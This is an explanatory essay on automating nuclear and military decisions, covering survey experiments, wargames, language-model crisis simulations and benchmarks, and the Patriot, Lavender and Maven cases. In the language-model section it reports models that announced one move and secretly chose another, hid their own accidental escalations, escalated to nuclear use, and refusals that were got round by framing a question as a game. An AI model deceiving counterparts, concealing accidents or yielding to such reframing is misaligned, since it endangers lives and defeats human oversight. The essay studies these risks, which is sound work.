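Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was in control, because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. This uncertainty should make no difference in the chicken calculation, because a target that thinks the chance of attack is equally likely to be 20% or 60% has the same average loss as one that is sure it is 40%. Uncertainty matters only to someone who gives extra weight to the worst case, as many people might when the worst case is nuclear war.

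They also suggest that MPs thought they could justify backing down more easily if they could tell voters about an unprecedented machine. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, because it did not measure the MPs' confidence in their estimates or their worries about voters. But the 2023 survey also suggests that credibility was not the only factor, since the higher perceived chance of nuclear use accounted for only a little over a quarter of automation's effect on opposition to crossing the line.

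MPs' estimates also suggest that many of them did not think the damage would be 20 times the stake. An MP who puts the chance of nuclear use at 39% and still supports crossing the line must, in the simple calculation, think that giving way would be at least 39% as bad as the attack. An MP could reasonably think this, because Putin threatened to use at least one weapon, not the whole arsenal, and abandoning Estonia might destroy the alliance that protects Britain. A rise in the chance of launch from 2% to 10% would not change that MP's decision, but it would change the decision of someone whose limit was 5%.

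The answers about accidents fit the calculation even less well. In the 2023 survey, automation raised by over 13 percentage points the perceived chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the line. It raised the perceived chance of nuclear use after NATO crossed the line by about as much. The difference between p and e therefore hardly changed, so these citizens had no more reason to give way. Yet nearly twice as many strongly opposed crossing the line. They seem to have reacted to how dangerous the whole situation felt rather than to how much of the danger NATO could avoid by obeying.

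Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident could help the country making the threat, since brinkmanship works by making the target feel at risk. The citizens' answers are consistent with this. But a target that thinks carefully should concede out of this fear only if conceding would end the danger, for example because Russia would then switch off the automated launch system.

Among MPs, the estimated increase in accident risk was 1.61 points, which was not statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz think politicians may have more faith than the public in the tests a government would run before using such a system. With 117 participants, the survey could also have missed a real difference of a few points. If leaders generally think as these MPs did, they have one less reason to avoid automating nuclear launch.

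Even a small extra risk of accidental nuclear war could cancel the threatening country's gain from automation. Suppose that this country would gain as much as the target would lose by giving way, and would lose 20 times that amount in a nuclear war. If automation made the target 9 percentage points more likely to give way, the expected gain would be 0.09 of the amount at stake. Raising the risk of accidental war by 0.45 percentage points would cancel that gain. This calculation favors automation because it leaves out the cases in which the target refuses and the machine fires as its owners intended. It also treats the 9-point change in MPs' support as a change in what Britain would do, which the survey did not measure.

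### Convincing a rival that the machine exists

Participants in the surveys were told that intelligence agencies had confirmed the machine existed. A real government would have to decide whether to believe another country's claim to have one, and Schwartz and Horowitz accept that this would be very hard to check. The owner would not share the program's source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. And if automation makes threats more effective, a government has a reason to announce a machine it has not built, since it would get the benefit without the danger of accidents.

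Even a doubtful claim might be enough. Suppose the target thinks there is a 2% chance that the leader would launch in person, a 90% chance that a working machine would launch, and a 90% chance that the claim to have one is a bluff. The overall chance of a launch is 0.1 × 90% plus 0.9 × 2%, or 10.8%. That is more than twice the 5% needed when the damage is 20 times the stake.

Schwartz and Horowitz expect most leaders to reject automated launch because it is dangerous and they dislike giving up personal control. They think a claim to have automated would be more believable from an autocrat who distrusts the army, or from a leader who is losing a war and willing to gamble. A leader who fears decapitation, or a defeat too fast to respond to, might also automate, but mainly to be sure of retaliating. A more secure second strike, the remedy Schelling proposed, would be useful in that case, but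 it would do less to stop a leader who wanted automated launch to help seize territory.

The 1999 fighting in Kashmir is also a reason for caution. Pakistan moved troops into Indian-controlled territory there, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the change, but India fought back and the plan failed. Political scientists who doubt that nuclear threats can win territory often cite this case. Schwartz and Horowitz do not claim to have refuted them, and describe the effects they found as "meaningful but modest".

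The surveys also have limits that a larger sample would not remove. Participants did not risk losing an ally by backing down or a city by refusing. The MPs all came from one country, which has its own nuclear weapons and leads the NATO force in Estonia. MPs in a country without nuclear weapons might give way more readily, and Estonian MPs might not give way at all. Most participants would not make the decision in a real crisis. The most important limit is that every participant was being threatened, so their answers show what a leader might gain by automating, but not whether people in charge of nuclear weapons would do it.

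### A crisis game with 580 players

Schneider and colleagues ran the same crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams, at military colleges, universities and a nuclear weapons laboratory, and online. About 71% of the players were American, and 16% described themselves as having nuclear expertise. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country called Our State, wrote a plan and chose from a list of sixteen actions. Players also explained their reasons in individual surveys.

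In the opening scenario, an equally strong neighbour called Other State stirs up an uprising in a disputed region of Our State and sends in security forces. In the later scenario, Other State invades, mobilises its nuclear forces and considers using them first.

The researchers randomly assigned each team an exploit, a vulnerability, both or neither. An exploit was a cyberattack on Other State's nuclear command system that would probably cut off its ability to launch nuclear weapons for an unknown time. A vulnerability in the team's own system meant that Other State could do the same to them.

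The vulnerability did not make teams more likely to use nuclear weapons. No team used them in the opening scenario. In the later one, 21% of the teams with only an exploit used them, compared with 11% of the teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. No team without an exploit used them. Many specialists would have expected the vulnerable teams to be the most dangerous, because a government that fears losing its ability to launch has a reason to fire while it still can, as in Schelling's account of surprise attack.

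These percentages describe only nine of the 97 teams that played the later scenario, so the gap between 21% and 11% could easily be chance. The link with exploits is less likely to be chance. About half the teams had an exploit, and if exploits made no difference, the probability that all nine teams would come from that half is roughly 1 in 500.

Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. The handouts described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost identical terms, with the same warnings about how long the effect would last. But players tended to trust their own cyberattack and play down the enemy's. In the later scenario, 82% of teams with only an exploit used it, as did 92% of teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability. More than 30% of the teams without an exploit wrote one into their plans anyway. Of the 43 teams whose written plans described an attempt to disable Other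 State's nuclear forces, 39 relied at least partly on a cyberattack.

Vulnerability often made players more careful. In teams with a vulnerability and no exploit, 60% of players in the opening scenario said the vulnerability led to nuclear restraint, and 48% said so in the later one. Some said they doubted whether their own weapons would work. But that doubt also gives a government a reason to look for a launch system that an enemy cannot cut off.

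### Teams that gave up control of the launch

Schneider and colleagues report that "many teams" turned to predelegation or automation so that they could still retaliate after a cyberattack. They do not say how many, although they did count the teams that used nuclear weapons or put them on alert. Their evidence for the turn to predelegation or automation is qualitative, mainly quotations from the plans of four teams, all of which had a vulnerability.

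As early as the opening scenario, one of these teams authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell Other State that it had done so. Another team would have announced that all its nuclear sites, including submarines, had automatic authority to retaliate if Our State suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. A third planned to emphasise "dead hand orders", and the fourth wanted to disconnect its command system and bring it "to an autonomous level".

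These plans combine a fear about communications with an attempt at commitment. Three of the four teams wanted the enemy to know what they had done, whereas the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. The team that threatened nuclear retaliation if it lost the war also went beyond Perimeter's purpose, because it wanted to use automatic launch to avoid a conventional defeat. That is close to the use Schwartz and Horowitz fear.

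Players with a cyber exploit often chose it because they thought it was less likely than an air strike to escalate the crisis and that Other State might not know who was responsible. A government that reasons this way could start a nuclear war if its opponent has already ordered commanders to answer a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, even though each side's plan seems sensible on its own. Announcing the order in advance might prevent this, but it would not help if an ordinary network failure looked like an attack.

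The game could not show how the teams' plans would have played out, because there was no live opponent. Each team wrote one plan per scenario, and the later scenario was the same whatever the team had done in the first. Schneider and colleagues designed it this way so they could compare teams directly. Many players wrote plans of the form "if they do this, we will do that", which suggests they were thinking ahead. But no team had to respond to a rival that had automated its weapons, or deal with a false alarm after automating its own.

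The researchers also made the vulnerability unusually severe. They note that a single cyberattack probably could not disable a country's nuclear command unless the system was highly centralised and had very few backups. The handout said it was unclear how to fix the problem, which discouraged participants from choosing to repair it instead.

Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, examines how a government could build a command network that is harder to disable. A network that sends all messages through a few large centres is efficient and easy to control, but the loss of one centre can bring down much of it. With many smaller centres and several routes between them, an attacker cannot be confident of disabling the whole network, but it costs more and is harder to control. Governments keep the number of command posts small partly so that no rogue official can order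 a launch. Keeping this protection may therefore leave a government with a vulnerable network, which is the problem that led some teams to predelegate or automate.

Schneider considers false data, which O'Brien also feared, even more dangerous than a broken link, because it may lead a warning centre's staff to distrust everything on their screens. Staff who distrust their data can at least wait, but an automatic system would wait only if its designers had foreseen the problem.

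Automating the launch decision also removes colleagues' chance to restrain a leader. In the 580-player game, one player acting as head of government said the rest of the team overruled and "impeached" them for pushing to use nuclear weapons. If an automatic system acted on orders that a cabinet had approved days earlier, colleagues would have no time to argue.

### RAND's game with autonomous forces

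In 2020, RAND published a wargame about automation in a conventional war. It was set in a future in which China dominates its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea try to balance its power, and all four countries have artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. The designers wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed.

RAND found that the speed of the autonomous systems led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. Raising the autonomy resembles a climber moving towards a cliff edge, because it makes the weapons more likely to act before anyone can stop them. A player could presumably lower it again, so raising it is a weaker but safer commitment than throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

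In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), study leader Yuna Wong recalls that the designers had wondered whether robots might destroy only each other, without anyone caring much. Instead, the fighting in the game grew until people died, and Wong says "it was a different game after that". The machines had escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage".

The deaths may help explain another RAND finding, that crewed weapons may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones. An enemy can hope that a country will accept the loss of a drone, but it must expect a response if it kills a ship's crew. Putting people in danger therefore helps commit a government to responding, and replacing them with machines could make its threats less believable. The argument for automated nuclear launch is the reverse, that machines make threats more believable. Both can be right, because a crew's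 presence makes leaders more likely to want to fight back, while automated launch is meant for a case in which they would not want to.

RAND's study was exploratory and reports on one game, so it cannot show how often autonomous weapons would cause escalation. Its players controlled conventional forces and might have been much more careful with nuclear ones. But the study does identify a problem that is missing from the chicken example, where drivers can see at once when the other car swerves. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that a side wants to de-escalate. If a machine cannot recognise that the target has given way, it may attack anyway, and a target that knows this has less reason to give way.

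## Language models as decision-makers in simulated crises

In RAND's game, people decided how much freedom to give to imaginary machines. Researchers have since put real AI systems in the role of leader. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, can read a description of a crisis, choose an action and write out its reasons. These simulations give a first idea of how a government would act in a crisis if it delegated its judgement to such a model or relied heavily on its advice.

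This research began with two studies in 2024. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, tested five models in wargames between invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts and reacted strongly to changes in the scenario.

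### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play, two at a time, as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 crisis games totaling 329 turns. Each model played six games against each of the other two and one against a copy of itself.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation and forecast the rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and privately chose its actual move, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. To simulate accidents, the program had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing any nuclear-level step, even a verbal one, with something more extreme. Only the side whose move was replaced knew it was an accident.

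At least one side made nuclear signals, such as alerts or threats, in every game. In 20 of the 21 games (95%), at least one side reached or passed the level that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. This count may slightly overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons, because two of the higher levels are only threats to destroy cities. Payne mentions three occasions on which a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the number of games with nuclear use is between 17 and 20. The 95% in the title of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) refers instead to games in which both sides made nuclear signals.

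Eight of the 30 options were concessions, the mildest being a symbolic gesture of restraint, and no model ever chose one. The most accommodating action they took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they did 45 times, in about 7% of their decisions. After a nuclear signal, threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time. Schwartz and Horowitz had found British MPs somewhat more willing to give way when a machine controlled the nuclear launch. A government that automated its threats for this reason would seldom get the result it wanted if its rival relied on a model like these.

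### How suspicion led to an all-out attack

In one scenario, Payne told each side that its opponent was preparing a massive nuclear strike, that whoever struck first would probably survive, and that "the window for preemptive action is closing rapidly". Gemini played this scenario against GPT-5.2. By Gemini's account, GPT-5.2 announced a final nuclear warning on three turns in a row while using nuclear weapons on a smaller but growing scale. On the fourth turn, Gemini concluded that the warnings were "rhetorical cover" for GPT-5.2's last preparations and launched an all-out nuclear attack. No other model deliberately chose that option in the tournament.

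GPT-5.2 had done less than it threatened each time, which is also how a side behaves if it hopes to frighten an opponent without going further. It did the same in another scenario, in which defeat meant the overthrow of the government. This time Gemini decided that "Alpha [GPT-5.2's country] is bluffing". GPT-5.2 then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule turned into an all-out attack. Gemini had drawn opposite conclusions from much the same behaviour, and could not check either one.

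The briefing accounts for part of the fear in Gemini's reasoning, which repeats the phrase about the closing window almost word for word. In Schelling's terms, Payne had told both players that the chance of attack was far above the level at which striking first makes sense. But it did not force either player to strike. When Claude played the same scenario, it wrote that its intelligence reports had significant gaps and that acting on them "could trigger the very nuclear exchange I'm trying to prevent". It began by returning its forces to their starting positions, and later won.

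Accidents, which occurred in 18 of the 21 games, also increased suspicion. The program told a model when its own action had escalated by accident and prompted it to consider telling its opponent, but no model ever did. Some wrote that the accident might be useful because the rival would now think them reckless. The rival treated the accident as deliberate. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent showed "a consistent escalation bias".

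An explanation might not have helped much. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. Claude's matched 84% of the time when little was at stake, but when the stakes were higher it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. A government whose system behaved like this would find it hard to convince a rival that a real accident was unintended.

### The effect of a deadline

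Nine of the games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and if neither side had won outright by then, whoever was ahead won. The results against other models differed greatly between the two conditions.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
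| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 kept its actions mild even while it was losing, and its opponents learned that they could escalate safely. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the last turn, wrote that "there is no future turn to recover", then used a nuclear weapon and won.

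The rules of the game explain much of this. Suppose a strike has a 50% chance of preventing a defeat, and retaliation would be 20 times as bad as the defeat. The strike is then worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below 2.5%. The rival can nearly always retaliate in the middle of a game, but it has no moves after the last turn, so the chance of retaliation then is zero. In a real crisis, a rival can still retaliate after a deadline. A model that had learned this difference might behave more cautiously in reality than in the game.

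Payne also admits that the tournament cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario. The games with deadlines included those in which a side faced a nuclear strike or the overthrow of its government, and the briefing for the overthrow games contained the words "all options must be considered". There is some evidence that the deadline itself had an effect, because GPT-5.2 de-escalated in earlier rounds of the first-strike scenario, when the program did not enforce the time limit. But those rounds were not among the nine open-ended games in the tournament.

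If time pressure makes language models less restrained, the effect matters most in missile warning, where the shortage of time is the main argument for automation. Officials might test a model in unhurried exercises, find it restrained, and then use it for real warnings, when it would be less restrained.

### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, takes a simpler approach than Payne's games. The researchers wrote 151 short scenarios about nuclear policy, varied the country that the model was advising, and added sentences that raised the pressure. They ran every version five times on each of eight models and collected about 380,000 answers.

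Half the scenarios concern escalation. In one, China has destroyed half the American nuclear arsenal with conventional weapons, and the model must advise the United States. It can recommend doing nothing, or threatening or using either conventional or nuclear force. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended a nuclear threat, on the grounds that a first strike would be disproportionate and a conventional response too weak.

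Across all the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23% for Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers were threats. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, a far lower rate than Payne's games would suggest.

The models' answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of the escalation prompts overall, with rates from 25% for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the options each time and used a setting that allows some randomness, and both probably contributed to the disagreement.

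This randomness would cause problems for a government that wanted to delegate decisions to a model, starting with testing it. If a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, an official who asks the question once has an 80% chance of missing this, and one who asks three times still has a 51% chance. Taking the majority of five answers would cut the rate of nuclear recommendations to about 6%. But on a question where the model recommends a nuclear option 60% of the time, majority voting would raise the rate to about 68%. Voting reduces the randomness without improving the model's underlying judgement. Gemini gave the most consistent answers on escalation, but it also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

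Inconsistency would also make the machine less useful for commitment, because a target that cannot predict how the machine will respond cannot be sure that it will be safer if it obeys.

The models' answers also depended on what the prompt told them. On average, they chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines. The rate rose for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, when added sentences called the situation a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. The staff who write the prompt would therefore have some influence over the recommendation, just as the KGB's choice of warning signs influenced its computer's estimates.

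Jensen and colleagues did not put the scenarios to human experts, so it is not known how experts would compare. People might also change their minds if asked the same hard question five times. But a government can question an adviser who changes their mind, and it normally has several advisers who remember their earlier advice.

### From simulations to real decisions

The most common objection is that a model may behave differently in a game than it would when advising a government. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, argue that such games produce data about language models and reveal little about how human leaders would behave. They suspect that models escalate because the published literature on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, while officials voice their doubts in private. Their argument is a good reason not to use models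 as stand-ins for people in a wargame. It is a weaker objection here, because a government that wants to delegate to a model needs data about the model.

It is still uncertain whether a model would behave the same way if the decision were real. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but answered when the same choice was a move in an academic game. A model might therefore be more cautious in real use than in a simulation. But the result also shows that rewording a request can get around this caution, and military staff routinely describe plans as exercises.

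A second objection concerns the options and goals that researchers give the models. In Payne's game, the side that chooses the more extreme action gains territory, and a threat to destroy cities counts for less until somebody has used a nuclear weapon. A model that plays to win has good reason to escalate under these rules. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) let models describe their own moves and set their own aims in a border dispute between two nuclear powers. The models found ways out of the crisis, even when one side had extra tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when that side was explicitly told to settle the dispute on its own terms.

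League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the free choice of moves or the lack of a set goal caused the difference. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article from the British defence institute RUSI, likewise reports simulations in which nuclear use usually stayed limited and most crises ended in a stalemate or a pause. By contrast, all of Payne's games produced a winner.

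Fixed options also distorted some of the benchmark's results. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" added to the choices. On arms control, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and in all 14 they proposed to cooperate on certain conditions. The original list offered only cooperation or refusal, which made the models look more hostile to agreements than they were.

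Payne's rates of nuclear use are therefore a poor forecast, but these findings don't make delegation look safer. A government that handed a crisis to a machine would have to give it a goal, and if the government feared its rival, that goal would probably be close to the one in League and Dawson's third game. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position* that wargames can expose failures in models that influence decisions but cannot show that a model is safe to use.

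The models in these studies are also out of date. Touchent tested some newer than Payne's, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, in a scenario where only one country had nuclear weapons and could win at once by using them. When that country was already winning comfortably, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 53% and GPT-5.2 in all of them. When Touchent asked in Japanese instead of English, Sonnet's rate fell to zero and Gemini's to 13%, while GPT-5.2 still launched 97% of the time.

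GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model in Payne's open-ended games and among the most willing to launch in Touchent's, so its behaviour in one setting did not predict its behaviour in the other. There is also no obvious reason to expect results for one generation of models to predict those for the next, and companies have since released stronger models than any of these. Jensen and colleagues recommend testing each system separately with the instructions, documents and tools it will use. A government would presumably have to repeat the tests whenever it changed any of these.

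## Air defence, target selection and drones in recent wars

Air defence crews were working with automated weapons long before language models existed. Their experience shows what can happen when a computer identifies a target and a person has a minute or less to disagree. Armies have since automated more of the work of finding ground targets and steering drones, though a human nearly always makes the formal decision.

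### Patriot in 2003

Patriot is an American system of radars, computers and launchers that shoots down aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode, its computer tracks and classifies objects, but an operator must authorise it to fire. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator is "in the loop" in the first mode and "on the loop" in the second.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he traces the logic of its automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because they were preparing for a nuclear war. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly. The Army introduced Patriot in 1984 with guidance that crews should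 not use the automatic mode.

The 1991 war against Iraq changed this practice. Ballistic missiles approach too fast for a person to control each step of an interception, so crews switched to automatic mode to fire at Iraqi Scuds. The Army was pleased with the results, and afterwards used less experienced crews and trained them less. Hawley warned in a 1992 paper against this reliance on automatic mode, but could not persuade the officials who developed the system and its training.

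On the night of 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an incoming anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft are meant to answer automatically. They received no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

The crew had about one minute to decide, according to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force inquiry. FlightGlobal adds that they were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. The inquiry found that several safeguards had failed before they had to choose:

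- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, when Iraq had only a few types, and a descending Tornado fitted them.
- The aircraft's transponder had a fault, probably a loss of power, that its crew did not know about.
- The battery had not loaded the codes for a second, simpler kind of query.
- Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider picture of air traffic.

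Instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. This crew formally controlled the launch, but almost nothing on their screens gave them a reason to refuse it. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But waiting would have been a poor choice if the target had been a real anti-radiation missile about to hit them. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent.

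Commanders then tried to add a second human check. They left the system in automatic mode but ordered crews to keep the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. On 2 April, by Hawley's account, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The officer either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, but the interceptor's seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot.

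Central Command found instead that two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Each group's report made the others "increasingly confident", and the centre ordered the launch of two missiles. Hawley led the Army's later study of the human errors, while Central Command relied on a formal investigation, so it is hard to say which account is right. The new check failed in both. In Hawley's account the officer gave an order without understanding its effect, while in Central Command's three groups took their agreement as confirmation, although batteries with the same kind of radar and software can easily make the same mistake.

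The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and hit eight and probably the ninth. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same thirty days, more than 4,000 for each missile. Patriot mistakenly engaged two of these flights, about 1 in 20,000, but because missiles were so rare, those mistakes made up 18% of its eleven engagements. The board concluded that a "largely automatic" protocol suited a heavy missile attack but not this war, and it recommended giving operators more control.

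The crews had also lost some of the skills they needed for that control. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and that some of their aircraft-tracking skills had "atrophied".

Speed was the main reason for automating Patriot, and the missile threat was real. After the second incident, the Air Force easily took back control by barring crews from firing, even in self-defence, without its controllers' approval. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get approval, so in Hawley's view the order removed Patriot from combat. By luck, Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to intercept. If it had, commanders would have had to choose between risking their troops and risking their own aircraft.

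The Army later taught crews to question the computer's classifications and added more oversight. In 2017 Hawley still thought their training was too short, and reported that similar errors occurred in tests whenever events departed from the script. He argued that a system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", whatever the rules require of the operators.

### Lavender and the demand for targets in Gaza

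A Patriot crew has to decide quickly because something may be about to hit it. Israeli officers choosing people to bomb in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 usually faced no such threat, but journalists have reported that they spent even less time on each decision.

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A second system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. A third, called "Where's Daddy?", alerted officers when a man marked as a suspect had entered his family home.

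The sources said that officers had checked a sample of several hundred names, found Lavender right about 90% of the time, and then received permission to use its lists widely. After that, some officers spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. Hill and Gerras quote one officer who felt they had "zero added value as a human" while doing dozens of these reviews a day.

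At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were not militants. Officers checked only that a target was male, which would not find most of these mistakes, because the sources said the errors included male civilians who shared a militant's name or had acquired a militant's old telephone. Officers had formal control because they could reject any name, but they lacked the time to use it.

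The Israeli military denied this account, saying that it does not use artificial intelligence to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that the system is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that its rules require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. Part of the dispute is about wording, since a program that combines sources and ranks people might fit both descriptions. The disagreement over the reported 20-second reviews is more serious because it concerns what officers did. Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Abraham's sources were anonymous and the system is secret, though six officers describing similar practices is better evidence than one.

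Fear of an automated rival does little to explain Lavender, because Hamas had no comparable system. Abraham's sources said superiors kept demanding more targets, and the military had wanted to produce them faster for years. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that analysts had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a machine introduced for the 2021 war produced 100 a day.

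Distrust may still have affected how much error commanders would accept. The sources said that in the early weeks officers were allowed to kill 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a single junior militant. A commander who accepts that many deaths from a correct identification has less reason to spend an hour preventing a mistaken one. But this explains the weak review better than the decision to automate. The military could have lengthened the reviews at any time during the war. It would have carried out fewer strikes, but it would not have risked the kind of sudden attack that makes a nuclear commander afraid to wait.

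### Maven and the war on Iran

The United States used a similar decision-support system, on a larger scale, in the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains the steps. Image-recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. The user selects it, compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all in the same program.

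Maven also used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic. According to The Decoder's summary of newspaper reports, the system suggested hundreds of targets with coordinates and priorities, recommended weapons, and assessed the legal grounds for a strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS calls ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House total of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

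CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor". In exercises, an Army corps using it needed about 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Much of the work saved is routine data collection. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran the project, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. On those rough figures, 2,000 people did as much analysis as 60 full-time analysts would. Even if Maven did all the collecting, 20 people would do only a third as much analysis for the same number of targets.

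The worst known error of the war came on its first day, when two Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in Minab. The strike killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Officials told the New York Times in March that the cause was probably human error, not new technology. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school.

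In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had sat with a military command for months, and Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, described pressure from Congress to publish it. In September, Bloomberg published its own investigation, which drew on officials involved in the unreleased Pentagon review. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, lists the causes Bloomberg gave as flawed intelligence, old satellite images, staff cuts and overreliance on AI. Erfan's headline overstates the role of AI, which was one of several causes.

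Commercial satellite images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch at the site. American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but recorded it in a system not connected to the main military database. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), relaying American reports, adds that some staff at Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. But a spokesperson for Palantir, which makes Maven, said that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence.

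Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that AI let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Acting before the enemy can react is a good reason to hurry when the target is a mobile missile launcher, but a weak one when it is a building that had stood in the same place for years and that analysts could have checked again before the war. Klare says the wider purpose was to hit Iranian forces so continuously that they could not recover. The pace came from the American plan of attack, much as Israel's came from a demand for targets, and there is no sign that Iranian automation forced it.

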